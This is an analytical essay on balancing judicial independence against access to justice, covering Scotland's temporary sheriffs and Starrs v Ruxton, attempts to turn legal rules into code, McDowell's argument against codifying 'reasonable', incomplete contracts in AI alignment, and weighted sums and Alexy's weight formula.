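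Ministers defended the system as a service to court users. In 1994 the Scottish Secretary, Ian Lang, told the UK Parliament that temporary sheriffs prevented cancelled sittings and longer waits (Hansard, 1994). They were also cheap. In *The demise of the temporary sheriff*, Gilmour (1999) calculated that they had sat for almost 6,300 days in the past year, equal to the work of 30 permanent sheriffs. He blamed the Treasury for their growing numbers, since the government paid them by the day, gave them no pension and could cancel a booking at short notice. Gilmour had an interest in the matter, as a temporary sheriff and the secretary of their association, which had been asking for longer appointments since 1993. But the government confirmed the daily pay and the lack of pensions in court.

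A temporary sheriff's appointment lasted until 31 December, and ministers could renew it each year. They could also end it early, and the law listed no grounds for doing so. In practice the Lord Advocate, a minister who also ran Scotland's prosecution service, made these decisions. He expected each temporary sheriff to sit for at least 20 days a year and, from 1998, normally to stop at 65. A booking clerk in the government's courts administration decided who worked on which day. Many temporary sheriffs hoped for a permanent post, and by the 1990s most new permanent sheriffs had served as temporary sheriffs first.

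Permanent sheriffs had much more job security. Ministers could remove one only if Scotland's two most senior judges had investigated and reported that the sheriff was unfit because of inability, neglect of duty or misbehaviour. Either House of Parliament could then annul the removal.

Hugh Starrs and James Chalmers went on trial before a temporary sheriff in Linlithgow on 5 May 1999. Two weeks later the Lord Advocate joined Scotland's new devolved government, whose members had no power to act against Convention rights. The two men argued that he could no longer prosecute them before a judge whose job depended on him, and the High Court of Justiciary agreed on 11 November.

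### Why the court found them dependent

The government's case rested on how the system worked in practice. Renewal was "virtually automatic" for anyone who was fit for the job, sat the required days and was under 65. Nobody had ended an appointment early since at least May 1997. Temporary sheriffs took the judicial oath and received training, and prosecutors had no say in which sheriff heard a case. The judges accepted all this and stressed that they weren't accusing any temporary sheriff or minister of doing anything improper.

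The judges ruled against the government anyway. The Lord Justice Clerk, who presided, thought it meant little that ministers hadn't used their power to end appointments, since they could wait a few months and not renew, or tell the booking clerk to stop calling. Lord Prosser went further and suggested that a temporary sheriff was, in practice, appointed afresh every time he was given a day's work. He saw the government's long account of its good practices as a perfect illustration of the problem, because the law required none of them.

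Lord Reed gave two reasons why good behaviour wasn't enough. A judge may be unknowingly influenced by hopes and fears about how the government will treat him. Independence also has to protect people in bad times as well as good, so it shouldn't be tested on the assumption that ministers will always show restraint. Lord Prosser added that even a dependent judge of great integrity may find it very hard to tell whether the dependence affects his work. If he is right, even the judge, who is best placed to observe the harm that independence is meant to prevent, can't reliably check for it.

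The age limit shows that the danger wasn't purely theoretical. The law allowed temporary sheriffs to serve until 70, but the government told Parliament in March 1999 that it had declined to renew some older ones to make room for younger recruits, whom it could test for permanent posts (Hansard, 1999). This may have been sensible staff management, but it also meant that renewal was automatic only until a minister changed his policy.

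The decisive faults were the power to dismiss temporary sheriffs at will and the yearly renewal of their appointments. The judges did not object to ministers making the original appointments. Daily pay without a pension was not a breach in itself, though Lord Reed thought it was one of the things that made a one-year renewable term objectionable. He rejected the complaint that temporary sheriffs continued to practise as lawyers, at least for criminal trials.

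The earlier European cases that the judges discussed don't fit a rule that a year is too short but some longer minimum is enough. A renewable term of four years counted against the military judges on Turkey's national security courts, while Belgian officers who sat on a military court for a few months at most were independent enough, as were members of an English prison board who served for three years or less. Lord Reed explained that the Belgian officers returned to their ordinary duties afterwards, rather like jurors, and that the prison board members were unpaid. Term length matters only as a rough guide to whether a judge has something to hope for or fear from the government.

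### What replaced them

Scotland immediately stopped using temporary sheriffs for new trials, which left about a quarter of the work without a judge. On the day of the judgment, Gordon Nicholson, who was in charge of the sheriff courts in Lothian and Borders, ranked their business by priority. Nicholson's *Practice Note* (1999) puts cases with someone in custody first, together with trials close to a legal time limit and trials with child or vulnerable witnesses. Children's referrals and mental health applications come next, followed by family disputes about children and various routine hearings. Other criminal trials are fourth, and full hearings of small claims are fifth, along with most inquiries into fatal accidents. A court that ran out of time had to drop the lowest-ranked cases first.

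This specifies one part of access to justice quite well, since a clerk without a law degree could apply most of it. It still needed an escape clause for accident inquiries of "considerable public importance", and it applied only "so far as is practicable". It also dealt only with how to share out a shortage of judges. The High Court had already decided there would be a shortage, without considering how long anyone would have to wait.

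Gilmour expected trials to be adjourned repeatedly and prosecutors to abandon many cases. He also foresaw that some accused people would complain that they weren't being tried within a reasonable time, a right that Article 6 guarantees in the same sentence as the right to an independent tribunal.

The Scottish Parliament abolished the office in the *Bail, Judicial Appointments etc. (Scotland) Act 2000* and created part-time sheriffs instead. Hansard (2000) records that the first of them started work in October 2000, eleven months after the judgment.

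| | Temporary sheriffs | Part-time sheriffs |
|---|---|---|
| Term | One year | Five years |
| Renewal | At ministers' discretion | Automatic, with listed exceptions |
| Early removal | By ministers, at will | By a tribunal, for inability, neglect of duty or misbehaviour |
| Legal experience | Five years | Ten years, as for permanent sheriffs |
| Days of work a year | At least 20, as a condition of renewal | A chance to sit for at least 20, and no more than 100 |
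| Number | 129 in 1999 | At most 60, unless the Scottish Parliament agrees to a change |

Scotland's most senior judge appoints the tribunal that can remove a part-time sheriff, so ministers can ask for an investigation but can't decide its result. Ministers keep some influence over renewal. Under the *Judicial appointments* part of the Act, a part-time sheriff can lose automatic reappointment for sitting on fewer than 50 days in five years, or because ministers have reduced the maximum number of part-time sheriffs. But a statute now sets these conditions, and ministers need the Scottish Parliament's approval to change the maximum.

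The new system solved most of the independence problem but reduced the courts' capacity somewhat. Sixty part-time sheriffs sitting for 100 days each would provide 6,000 days a year, slightly fewer than the temporary sheriffs had provided, and few people with a legal practice to run would want to sit that often. Permanent sheriffs, on permanent sheriffs' salaries, would have to cover the remaining days, or cases would have to wait.

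Even informed people couldn't work out the new rules from the judgment alone. Gilmour studied it closely within weeks and concluded that renewable terms were now impossible and that part-time judges, like permanent ones, would have to be appointed for as long as they behaved well. The Scottish Parliament instead chose renewable five-year terms. Both solutions respond to the court's reasons, but the court had declined to say in the abstract what would be enough.

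People convicted by temporary sheriffs also challenged the results. LCCSA's *David Cameron Millar v Procurator Fiscal (Elgin)* (2001), a summary by an association of criminal solicitors, reports that the Privy Council, then the final court for such questions, quashed the convictions or sentences of four of them. The right to an independent tribunal could not be compromised unless the accused had validly waived it. The Law Society of Scotland's *Temp sheriffs immune after all* (2007) reports that five Scottish judges decided six years later that human rights legislation did protect such convictions, though courts had by then quashed scores of them. That decision concerned statutory protection for the convictions, so it didn't restore the old system.

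Scotland still makes some temporary appointments. The Judiciary of Scotland's *New Temporary Judges Appointed* (2026) announces that ministers have chosen four sheriffs to act as temporary judges in the High Court. If they can return to their office as sheriffs, they have less to lose than a lawyer whose only judicial post expires in December. Lord Reed made a similar point about an Irish special court. The government could remove its members at will, but they were serving or retired judges of the ordinary courts.

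### Immunity and productivity targets

More money would have eased the Scottish conflict by paying for enough permanent sheriffs to do all the work. Extra money is less help to people who want to sue a judge.

If disappointed litigants could sue judges for damages, judges might consider who was likely to sue when deciding cases. For this reason the UN's Basic Principles recommend that judges have personal immunity from such claims, while still allowing appeals and compensation from the state. The drawback is that someone whom a judge has seriously wronged can't sue the judge for damages.

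Stump v Sparkman (1978) shows how severely judicial immunity can limit access to justice. In 1971 an Indiana judge, Harold Stump, approved a mother's request to have her 15-year-old daughter sterilised. He held no hearing and appointed nobody to represent the girl, who was told that she was having her appendix out. She learned the truth after she had married and tried to have children. The US Supreme Court ruled by five votes to three that she couldn't sue Stump. The court held that approving the petition was a judicial act and that he had not acted in the "clear absence of all jurisdiction", so he was immune even if he had made a grave error or acted maliciously.

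The European Court of Human Rights also accepted a legal privilege for judges in Ernst v Belgium (2003), but paid more attention to what the injured people could do instead. Police had searched the homes and offices of four journalists while investigating leaks from the courts. The journalists' criminal complaint failed because Belgian law gives judges special protection against prosecution by private parties. The court found that the searches violated the journalists' rights to privacy and free expression. It found no breach of their right of access, partly because they could still sue the Belgian state. This seems a better arrangement than Indiana's, since it keeps most of the protection for judges and lets injured people seek compensation. They still can't get a court to hold the judge personally responsible, and some may want that more than money.

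Productivity targets, such as a monthly quota of judgments, bring judicial independence and access to justice into conflict in everyday administration. Judges who work slowly without good reason keep people from justice, but whoever enforces a target gains power over them. Scotland's temporary sheriffs had a mild form of target, a requirement to sit for 20 days a year. The Lord Justice Clerk observed that it tended to discourage people who wanted to sit only occasionally and to favour those hoping for promotion, who also had most reason to worry about what the Lord Advocate thought of them.

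A target can even favour one side. The US Social Security Administration asked the judges who hear its benefit appeals to decide 500 to 700 cases a year. Their association sued, arguing among other things that the pressure pushed judges towards granting benefits, because a refusal takes more work to justify. A federal appeals court rejected the case in 2015, in Association of Administrative Law Judges v Colvin, holding that it was a dispute about working conditions and belonged in the civil service's complaints system. These judges work for a government agency and so have less independence than a sheriff, but their argument would apply to any court where one outcome takes more work to justify than the other.

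### Do the two values really conflict?

One could reasonably object that independence and access support each other. A hearing before a judge who fears the government is little use to someone with a claim against it, and an independent court doesn't protect people who can't afford to use it. Lord Reed treated the two as a single guarantee in Starrs, where he wrote that Article 6 guarantees "access to independent courts". Eighteen years later he gave the lead judgment in UNISON, in which independent judges struck down the government's fees to protect access. Some reforms also help both values, or help one without harming the other. For example, letting a tribunal rather than a minister decide whether a part-time sheriff is unfit makes the sheriff more secure and needn't delay cases.

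The objection holds for a large share of what courts and governments do. It also makes the balance easier to specify, because an adviser could recommend every reform of this kind without knowing how much either value is worth. The difficulty starts once those reforms are in place. A country that still wants shorter queues may then have to use judges it can call in and send away as needed, or press its existing judges to work faster.

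A better version of the objection is that the real conflict is with money. Gilmour reported that officials were known to refuse longer appointments partly because they feared having to pay pensions. With a larger budget, Scotland could have had both secure judges and short waiting times, and its ministers could be blamed for presenting a decision made partly to save money as a hard choice. But every government has a limited budget for courts and has to choose between the two values when spending it. In the parliamentary answer in which he praised temporary sheriffs for keeping waiting times down, Lang also said that there had to be a balance between temporary and permanent sheriffs. He had therefore decided, after consulting the senior sheriffs, to appoint three more permanent ones, but he didn't explain why he chose that number.

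## Open-textured terms: why legal language does not settle its own code

A legislature that wanted a machine to apply its chosen balance between judicial independence and access to justice could write rules or standards. A rule fixes its conditions in advance, as in "No court may ask a judge for more than 40 judgments a month." A standard, such as "Nobody may put undue pressure on a judge," leaves whoever applies it to decide what counts as undue pressure.

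The legal economist Louis Kaplow compared the costs of rules and standards in *Rules versus Standards* (1992). Rules cost more to write, because lawmakers have to work out the details beforehand, while standards cost more each time someone applies them. If a rule costs £1 million more to write than a standard but saves £100 on every case, it pays for itself after 10,000 cases. Speeding cases easily exceed that number. Disputes over whether a government has put undue pressure on its judges are much rarer, which may be one reason the law on judicial independence relies so heavily on standards.

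A programmer would prefer rules because a computer can easily compare two numbers. But most rules also contain words, and someone has to decide what those words cover.

### Vehicles in the park

In 1958 the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart imagined a rule that forbids vehicles in a public park. A car is clearly a vehicle, which puts it in what Hart called the core of the word's meaning. He called the debatable cases, such as bicycles, toy cars and aeroplanes, the penumbra. *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, an article that applies the AI concept of specification to legal rules, adds electric wheelchairs and drones, which the drafters may never have thought about. It compares a rule's purpose to an ideal specification and the rule's wording to a design specification. "Vehicle" is then a proxy for whatever the drafters wanted to prevent, perhaps accidents, fumes, noise or some weighted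 combination of them.

In *The Concept of Law* (1961), Hart gave two reasons why lawmakers can't avoid such cases. They can't foresee every combination of facts, and so they haven't fully decided what they want. People who ban vehicles to keep a park peaceful may never have considered whether a child can drive an electric toy car there. When a child does, somebody has to decide how much peace to give up for the child's fun, and a dictionary definition of "vehicle" can't settle that. A dispute over the meaning of a word can therefore be a dispute over how to weigh one interest against another.

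Hart's critic Lon Fuller doubted that a rule's wording settles even its core cases. Suppose some veterans want to put a working military truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. The truck is a vehicle by any ordinary definition, but it would not put anyone at risk of being run over. *An experimental guide to vehicles in the park* (2020) describes how the Hart–Fuller debate made the rule against vehicles in the park a central example in legal theory. In its experiments, people used both the text and the purpose of a rule to judge whether someone had broken it, and the text generally mattered more.

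Hart took the term "open texture" from the philosopher Friedrich Waismann, who distinguished it from vagueness in his essay *Verifiability* (1945). "Heap" is vague because people have never settled how many grains make one. "Gold" isn't vague in normal use, but if someone found a substance that passed every chemical test for gold and gave off a new kind of radiation, we would have to decide whether to call it gold, because our past use of the word doesn't cover the case. Waismann thought that more accurate rules could remove vagueness, but that no definition could anticipate every such case.

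Almost every descriptive word has open texture in this sense, so open texture alone can't explain why legal terms are harder to specify than image labels. Undecided cases are much more common in court than in photographs, because people tend to settle disputes that have an obvious answer and lawyers are paid to find arguments the drafters missed. The decisions also have greater consequences, since whoever decides whether a one-year appointment is compatible with independence also decides how much independence people will get.

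A clear term can also give the wrong result. Frederick Schauer, in *Playing by the Rules* (1991), called a rule overinclusive if it covers cases that its purpose doesn't, and underinclusive if it misses cases that its purpose covers. If the only point of the park rule is to protect visitors from diesel fumes, it needlessly bans electric cars. If the point is to stop loud music, it misses portable speakers. The 55 mph limit has both faults, since some driving above 55 is safe and some below it is dangerous. Schauer still thought it easier to follow and enforce consistently than "drive safely". A designer could sensibly accept some wrong results, if they are tolerable, in return for a specification that everyone can apply.

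### Fifty-two programs for one speed limit

Speeding looks like an ideal offence to automate because, in most places, the driver's intentions don't matter, only whether they exceeded the limit. In *Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?* (2013), Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog, John Nelson and Gregory Conti tested this by asking 52 programmers to automate enforcing speed limits.

Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013) reported that the programmers were third-year computer science students at West Point, the US military academy. They received speed data from a Toyota Prius's on-board computer and a file of speed limits that the researchers had made by hand to be realistic. The trip was an hour-long commute, and the students did not collaborate, according to *Strict-ish liability?*, a post on the Oxford philosophy blog Practical Ethics. They had two weeks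 to write programs that counted violations and issued mock tickets. One group was to follow the letter of the law and another its intent. A third received a detailed written specification that a computer scientist and a lawyer had checked.

For the same trip, the programs issued anything from no tickets to one for every sensor reading above the limit. Hartzog, Conti and colleagues (2015) wrote in *Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement* that the experiment showed a typical driver could get over 500 tickets in an hour. The route had at most two police cars on any given day, and often none.

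The programmers had to make choices that the speed limit didn't settle: whether each reading was a separate offence or a continuous stretch of speeding counted as one, whether a longer stretch was worse, and whether to allow a margin, as police officers commonly do by ignoring the first 5 to 10 mph. To see how much these choices matter, suppose a sensor takes one reading a second, and a car exceeds the limit by 2 mph for 100 seconds, later by 6 mph for 40 seconds, and finally by 12 mph for 5 seconds.

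| What the program counts as an offence | Tickets |
|---|---|
| Every reading above the limit | 145 |
| Every continuous stretch above the limit | 3 |
| Every stretch more than 5 mph above the limit | 2 |
| Every stretch more than 10 mph above the limit | 1 |
| Every stretch more than 10 mph above the limit that lasts at least 10 seconds | 0 |

A programmer could defend any of these. With a strict count of readings, the number of tickets depends on how often the sensor takes one, though this approach may seem the most faithful to the text. A margin also has a practical justification, since Practical Ethics reports that hills pushed the test car over the limit even when its cruise control was set exactly to it.

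Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013) reports that the researchers asked the programmers whether they would drive on roads policed by their own programs. All but one said no, and she would agree if she could build in a secret exemption for herself. So the programs enforced rules that the programmers themselves didn't want as law.

The experiment is weaker evidence against automation than it may seem. The researchers caused some of the spread by giving the groups different instructions, and the programmers had no legal training. A legislature could also supply the missing choices, for example by setting a margin of 5 mph and counting each stretch once, and the programs would then mostly agree. The researchers themselves recommended a proper software specification and rigorous testing. They also warned against leaving the coding to outside contractors, because seemingly minor details require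 decisions by someone with the authority to make rules.

Other gaps are harder to fill in advance. Hartzog and colleagues point out that a driver may be justified in speeding to get someone to hospital, and that a car may slide through a stop sign on snow while its sensors record that the wheels had stopped. They want a person to review cases at some stage of any automated system. A legislature could add an exception for medical emergencies, but it would have to define an emergency and decide how fast a driver may go in one.

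### Laws that run as programs

Some legislation has gone into code well. Marek Sergot, Fariba Sadri, Robert Kowalski and three colleagues translated much of the British Nationality Act 1981 into Prolog, a programming language in which the programmer writes down facts and rules and the computer works out what follows from them. The first section of the Act gives citizenship to certain people born in the United Kingdom. In simplified form, it becomes:

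X is a British citizen if  
X was born in the UK after the Act came into force, and  
Y is a parent of X, and  
Y was a British citizen or settled in the UK when X was born.

*The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program* (Sergot, Sadri and colleagues, 1986) observes that much legislation is "basically definitional". The Act creates the status it defines, so no independent evidence about who is "really" a British citizen could show that the definition is wrong. By contrast, a definition of safe driving that sets a limit below 60 is wrong if someone drove safely at 60. People can still object to the Act's definition on moral grounds. As Parliament first wrote it, an unmarried father generally didn't count as a parent for the purpose of citizenship. Many people would find that rule unjust, but it is no harder to program than the opposite rule.

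Most of the inputs also come from records such as birth certificates and passports, but some parts resist coding. Whether a parent is "settled" depends partly on whether they are ordinarily resident in the country, which can be debatable. An applicant for naturalisation has to be of good character. A program can check her dates of residence, but unless someone defines good character further, it can establish only that she qualifies if she is of good character. This division of labour is useful, but a person still has to judge her character.

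Tax law offers similar advantages. *Programming Languages and Law* (2022) describes M++, a language for the French tax code whose programs follow the law clause by clause. This makes it easier to compare the code with the provisions it implements, and the language also lends itself to proofs of correctness. Denis Merigoux, Nicolas Chataing and Jonathan Protzenko developed Catala, a language for turning statutes into programs, and used it to code French family benefits. Discover's *Programming Language Converts Laws Into 'Provably Correct' Computer Code* quotes them as saying that some areas of tax law leave "little room for interpretation" and essentially describe an algorithm. Catala allows a general rule to have exceptions, as statutes usually do, so that a lawyer can check the code beside the text. A proof can establish that a program computes what its author specified, but not that the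 author read the statute correctly.

Tax and benefit rules also apply to millions of people, so by Kaplow's reasoning it is worth the effort to write them in detail. And the state has to arrive at a number. If a statute doesn't say how to round a payment to the nearest euro, officials can choose a method and apply it to everyone, and few people will care which one they choose.

*When logic lays down the law* (2018) proposes that logicians write some legal texts, but only in well-delimited fields where removing ambiguity is both possible and desirable. Removing it is not always desirable, because lawmakers sometimes choose a word like "reasonable" so that a judge will look at the whole case.

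Programmers can make mistakes even when they translate a suitable statute into code. In *Code-ifying the Law*, Escher, Bilik and colleagues (2024) gave 15 teams part of the US Bankruptcy Code, chosen because it mixed clear provisions with less clear ones. Nine teams consisted only of computer scientists, and six paired a computer scientist with an upper-level law student. Their tools mostly gave wrong legal advice and made the law look stricter than it is, even when the team included a law student. The participants didn't notice the errors. They were students working to a short deadline, so the result doesn't show what a well-funded team could achieve, although Escher and colleagues note that real legal software is often built under similar conditions. A programmer who doesn't know how courts read a phrase will probably still choose some meaning for it, and the software's users may never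 learn that other readings were possible.

### The argument that "reasonable" has no code

The successes come mostly from laws with few evaluative terms. A sceptic about specification needs to show that terms such as "reasonable" and "independent" differ in kind, so that even careful drafting could not turn them into a list of conditions. The best-known argument for this comes from John McDowell's essay *Virtue and Reason* (1979). McDowell was writing about moral virtue, but his argument can be applied to legal terms. He followed Aristotle in holding that general principles of conduct are true only for the most part.

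1. Competent people can apply "reasonable" to new cases, and can recognise some applications as correct and others as mistaken.
2. For any finite list of conditions that avoids words like "reasonable" and "fair", there will be cases in which applying the list mechanically gives a result that these people reject.
3. They need not have changed their minds. They may reject the result because of what they understood by the word all along, which the list failed to capture.
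4. Adding an exception for the new case only produces another finite list, to which the second premise applies again.

It follows that no finite list of such conditions can replace the term.

The first premise is hard to deny, though competent people also disagree about many cases. The third matters because without it, a defender of the list could say that the list was correct until people's values changed. The fourth adds nothing if the second holds for every list. So the argument depends almost entirely on the second premise, which McDowell doesn't prove. He appeals to experience, and thinks that anyone without a prior commitment to codes will find it implausible that a mature moral outlook could fit into one.

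McDowell does try to remove a reason for resisting the premise, the belief that people who apply a word consistently must be following a formula, even if they can't state it. He uses Ludwig Wittgenstein's example of a pupil who learns to add two and correctly writes 2, 4, 6 and so on up to 1,000, but then continues with 1,004 and 1,008 and insists that he is going on in the same way. Giving the pupil a formula may not help, because he may misapply that too. McDowell concludes that even in arithmetic, consistency rests on people sharing a sense of what counts as going on in the same way. So consistent judgments about what is kind or reasonable aren't evidence of a hidden formula.

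This weakens one argument for codes, but it can't show that "reasonable" is harder to codify than "add two", which a pocket calculator can do. Evidence of a difference has to come from attempts to write the conditions down, and those attempts favour McDowell. When the European Court of Human Rights decides whether a case took longer than a reasonable time, it considers how complex the case was, how the applicant and the authorities behaved, and what was at stake for the applicant. It has no formula for combining these factors, and deciding whether a case is complex also takes judgment. The Canadian Supreme Court's conditions for judicial independence look more like a checklist, but one of them is that nobody can remove a judge arbitrarily, and "arbitrarily" is also evaluative.

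In *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2000), Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith object that people learn evaluative words from a limited number of examples. If the things we call reasonable had nothing in common that we could describe in other terms, it would be a mystery how anyone learned to apply the word to new cases. They conclude that there must be a pattern. A follower of McDowell can answer that there is one, but that only someone who shares the concerns behind the word can see it. For example, a driver with no interest in other people's safety would struggle to learn which manoeuvres count as reckless.

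Which side is right makes little difference to someone who has to write the list, because a pattern that nobody can state cannot be written into a statute. A system that learns from examples may still be able to use the pattern, and language models can apply a standard without anyone having listed its conditions. McDowell's conclusion does not rule this out, because it concerns only replacing a standard with a code.

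The argument also doesn't establish how often a list would fail. A list that gave an unacceptable result in one case out of 10,000 would still satisfy the second premise, and it would probably be more reliable than most judges. To reject codes in practice, the sceptic needs evidence that the failures are frequent or serious. For judicial independence, even rare failures could well be serious, because a government that wanted to control its judges would look for methods the list had left out.

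### Adding more detail

When a list fails, adding more detail sometimes fixes it. *The Governance Misspecification Problem* describes how the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1967 not to place nuclear weapons in orbit. The Soviet Union then developed missiles that entered an orbital path but came down before completing a full circle, so they were never technically "in orbit". In 1979, once both sides knew about this gap, they closed it by agreeing to a ban that named these fractional orbital missiles.

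Detail can also cause the failure. In the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, the US Congress set out a complicated royalty scheme for devices that made digital copies of music. It expected digital tape recorders to become common in the home. The Act's definition of a digital musical recording excluded anything stored on an object that also held computer programs, and so excluded hard drives. An appeals court held that the Act didn't cover the Rio, an early MP3 player that copied music from computers. The judges acknowledged that their reading would "effectively eviscerate the Act", but thought the text required it. The law was obsolete in less than six years. A shorter definition might have covered the Rio and later the iPod.

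A Canadian case is more relevant to balancing judicial independence and access to justice. Canada's constitution gives anyone charged with an offence the right to a trial within a reasonable time. In R v Jordan (2016), the Supreme Court of Canada set a ceiling of 18 months for trials in provincial courts and 30 months in superior courts, not counting delay that the defence causes. Courts presume that a longer delay is unreasonable, but the prosecution can justify it by showing exceptional circumstances. Below the ceiling, the accused can still establish that the delay was unreasonable by showing, among other things, that the case took markedly longer than it reasonably should have.

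A computer could apply the ceilings to most cases, once someone had decided which delays were the defence's fault. That is more than one would expect from a strict reading of the sceptic's position. But five judges chose the numbers, partly based on what the courts could manage, rather than deriving them from the meaning of "reasonable". The other four rejected numerical ceilings. The majority also used the word "reasonably" again in the test for cases below the ceiling, because they didn't trust the number to be right every time.

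More detail therefore narrows the gap where cases are common and similar, and where someone has the authority to pick a number. It helps less with rare events and with people looking for a way round the text.

### A separate rule for every situation

Anthony Casey and Anthony Niblett suggest a more radical solution in *The Death of Rules and Standards* (2017). On Kaplow's account, lawmakers have to choose between rules, which are crude but easy to follow, and standards, which fit each case but leave people unsure what the law requires. Casey and Niblett argue that this choice exists because it has taken too much effort to work out precise instructions for every situation in advance. As prediction gets easier, a legislature could state a general objective and let machines turn it into "micro-directives", which are specific commands for a particular person at a particular moment. A traffic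 light is a simple version, since it signals when to stop and drivers don't have to judge whether it is reasonable to cross.

With enough data, a car's dashboard could show one speed limit to an experienced driver on a dry morning and a lower one to a tired driver in the rain. Schneier on Security's *AI and Microdirectives* describes a future in which people receive such instructions all day, including instructions about what they may say online, from a system so complex that nobody can explain its reasoning. Anyone who disobeyed could be prosecuted, with the system's records as evidence.

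Micro-directives would remove much of the difficulty with open-textured words. An instruction to drive at no more than 43 mph for the next minute leaves little room for borderline cases, and it needn't be overinclusive, because it applies to one driver on one stretch of road. No one has to write a finite list of conditions for "safe" either. Micro-directives would be a good solution if uncodifiability were the only obstacle.

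But the machine needs an objective before it can calculate anything. To set the speed limit, it needs a figure for how many minutes of travel are worth a given risk of death. A legislature could perhaps supply that figure, since governments already put a money value on reducing such risks when they plan roads. To decide whether a court should bring in a temporary judge next Tuesday, the machine would need a measure of how much independence is worth giving up to hear a case three months sooner, which is the balance it was supposed to work out.

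The designer could have the machine predict what a good judge would decide and issue that prediction as the directive. The machine would then depend on past judgments and do worst on new kinds of case, where standards are most useful. In this field there is also a particular drawback. If a government's system gave each judge precise directives for every situation, the directives themselves would put pressure on the judges, no matter how well the system predicted what they would have done anyway.

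### Incomplete contracts and incomplete objectives

Businesses have long had to work with what economists call incomplete contracts, which don't state what each party must do in every possible circumstance. The parties may fail to foresee an event, find it too expensive to write terms for it, or know that no court could verify whether it had happened. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, a computer scientist, and Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar and economist, argue in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) that reward functions are incomplete for much the same reasons.

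They use the example of a robot that earns reward for carrying boxes across a room. When a vase is in its path, the robot takes the shortest route and knocks it over, because the reward function doesn't mention vases. A human worker paid by the box would walk around the vase, even though the contract doesn't mention it either. The worker knows that an employer would be angry, that a court would probably read a duty of care into the contract, and that other people would think badly of someone for smashing things to save a few seconds. The contract works because courts and shared norms supply its missing terms, whereas the robot has only its reward function to go on.

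The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in 1991 that when a contract can reward only the measurable part of a job, strong incentives for that part can draw effort away from the rest, so a fixed salary may work better. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield draw on this research, but their main proposal is to build machines that, like human workers, can learn to predict which actions a community would approve of or punish, and use those predictions to fill the gaps in their stated objectives.

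On this view, it is a mistake to expect a specification to be complete. "Reasonable" in a statute would be an instruction to consult norms outside the text, and a machine with good enough access to those norms could follow it. This is a strong reply to the argument that, because evaluative terms can't be codified, machines can't work with them at all.

The proposal does need norms that people agree on. Almost everybody agrees about the vase. But if a ministry pays judges a bonus for clearing old cases, some lawyers will see improper pressure and others sensible management, and predicting both reactions accurately would not settle which one a machine should act on. In contract law, such disagreements go to a court, which normally has no stake in the result. Disputes about judicial independence lack such a neutral party. In Starrs v Ruxton, permanent judges decided how secure a judge's job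 has to be, and leaving the question to ministers would have given it to the people whose power over judges was in dispute.

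## Weighing one value against another: common scales, weighted sums and Alexy's formula

Even if a legislature defined undue pressure and unreasonable delay in complete detail, a machine might still be unable to choose between a court system with more pressure and one with more delay. It also needs a rule for how much of one to accept in return for less of the other. The simplest such rule is a weighted sum, which multiplies an option's score on each value by a weight for that value's importance and adds up the results.

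### Three designs for a court system

Suppose a ministry is considering three designs. Design A has a few judges with permanent posts, design C has many judges on short contracts, and design B is a compromise between them. An adviser scores each design from 0 to 1 on judicial independence and access to justice, and for now everyone accepts the scores.

| Design | Independence | Access | Sum with equal weights | Product | Lower of the two scores |
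|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.55 | 0.18 | 0.2 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.55 | 0.18 | 0.2 |

All three are Pareto-optimal, which means that for each design, no other is at least as good on both values and better on one. The adviser therefore can't rule any of them out without weighing the values against each other.

Let w be the weight on independence, somewhere between 0 and 1, and let 1 − w be the weight on access. The weighted sums are

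A: 0.9w + 0.2(1 − w) = 0.2 + 0.7w

B: 0.5w + 0.5(1 − w) = 0.5

C: 0.2w + 0.9(1 − w) = 0.9 − 0.7w

As w rises, A's total goes up and C's goes down. They meet at w = 0.5, where both are 0.55, so the better of A and C always scores at least 0.55, and B never wins. Even if the ministry thinks the compromise is best, it can't make the machine choose it by adjusting the weights.

This is because a weighted sum gives an extra 0.1 of access the same value whether people have hardly any access or a great deal, so A's high score on independence can fully make up for its very low score on access. If B had scored 0.6 on both values, it would have won for any w between about 0.43 and 0.57.

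Multiplying the scores instead of adding them selects B, because a low score on either value makes the product low. Ranking the designs by their lower score also selects B. So does requiring a score of at least 0.5 on independence and then choosing the design with the most access. Scotland roughly followed this last method when it replaced its temporary sheriffs. It treated secure appointments as a requirement and then looked for a way to cover the work.

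Choosing between these formulas is itself a value judgment, and the scores can't settle it, because people who agree on the scores can still prefer different formulas. Someone who thinks independent judges are little use to people who can't reach them will prefer the product to the sum, while someone who thinks any gain in either value is worth having may prefer the sum.

The formulas also require different things of the scores. Multiplying scores requires a scale with a true zero. If the adviser had scored independence from 1 to 2 instead of from 0 to 1, adding 1 to each design's independence score, the products would be 0.38 for A, 0.75 for B and 1.08 for C, and C would win. Adding 1 doesn't change which design has the highest weighted sum. But replacing every score with its square root can change that, even though it leaves the designs in the same order on each value. With equal weights,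 A and C now total about 0.70 and B about 0.71, so B has the highest weighted sum. If the scores record only which design is more independent and which gives more access, there is no fact about which design has the higher total.

### Alexy's weight formula

Lawyers have their own formula for weighing. In many countries, a court that reviews a restriction on a constitutional right asks whether the restriction is proportionate, which partly means asking whether the harm to the right outweighs the purpose. The philosopher Jürgen Habermas thought there were no rational standards for this, so that judges weigh either arbitrarily or by unreflective habit. Robert Alexy (2003), in *On Balancing and Subsumption*, replied that weighing has a structure, which he wrote as

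W_i,j = (I_i × W_i × R_i) / (I_j × W_j × R_j)

Here i is the principle that a measure restricts, and j is the principle that it serves. W_i,j is the weight of principle i relative to principle j in the case at hand. The other terms are:

- I_i is how seriously the measure interferes with principle i, and I_j is how seriously principle j would suffer without the measure.
- W_i and W_j are the abstract weights of the principles, meaning their importance apart from the case. Alexy gives life a higher abstract weight than the general freedom to act as one likes.
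- R_i and R_j are the reliability of the factual assumptions about each principle.

Interference and abstract weight are each 1 if light, 2 if moderate and 4 if serious or high. Reliability is 1 if the assumptions are certain, 1/2 if they are plausible and 1/4 if they are merely not evidently false. If the result is above 1, principle i prevails and the measure is disproportionate. If it is below 1, principle j prevails, and if it is exactly 1, there is a stalemate. *Limited Review in Balancing Fundamental Rights* explains that, on the usual definition, an interference is disproportionate only if it outweighs the purpose, so the measure stands in a stalemate.

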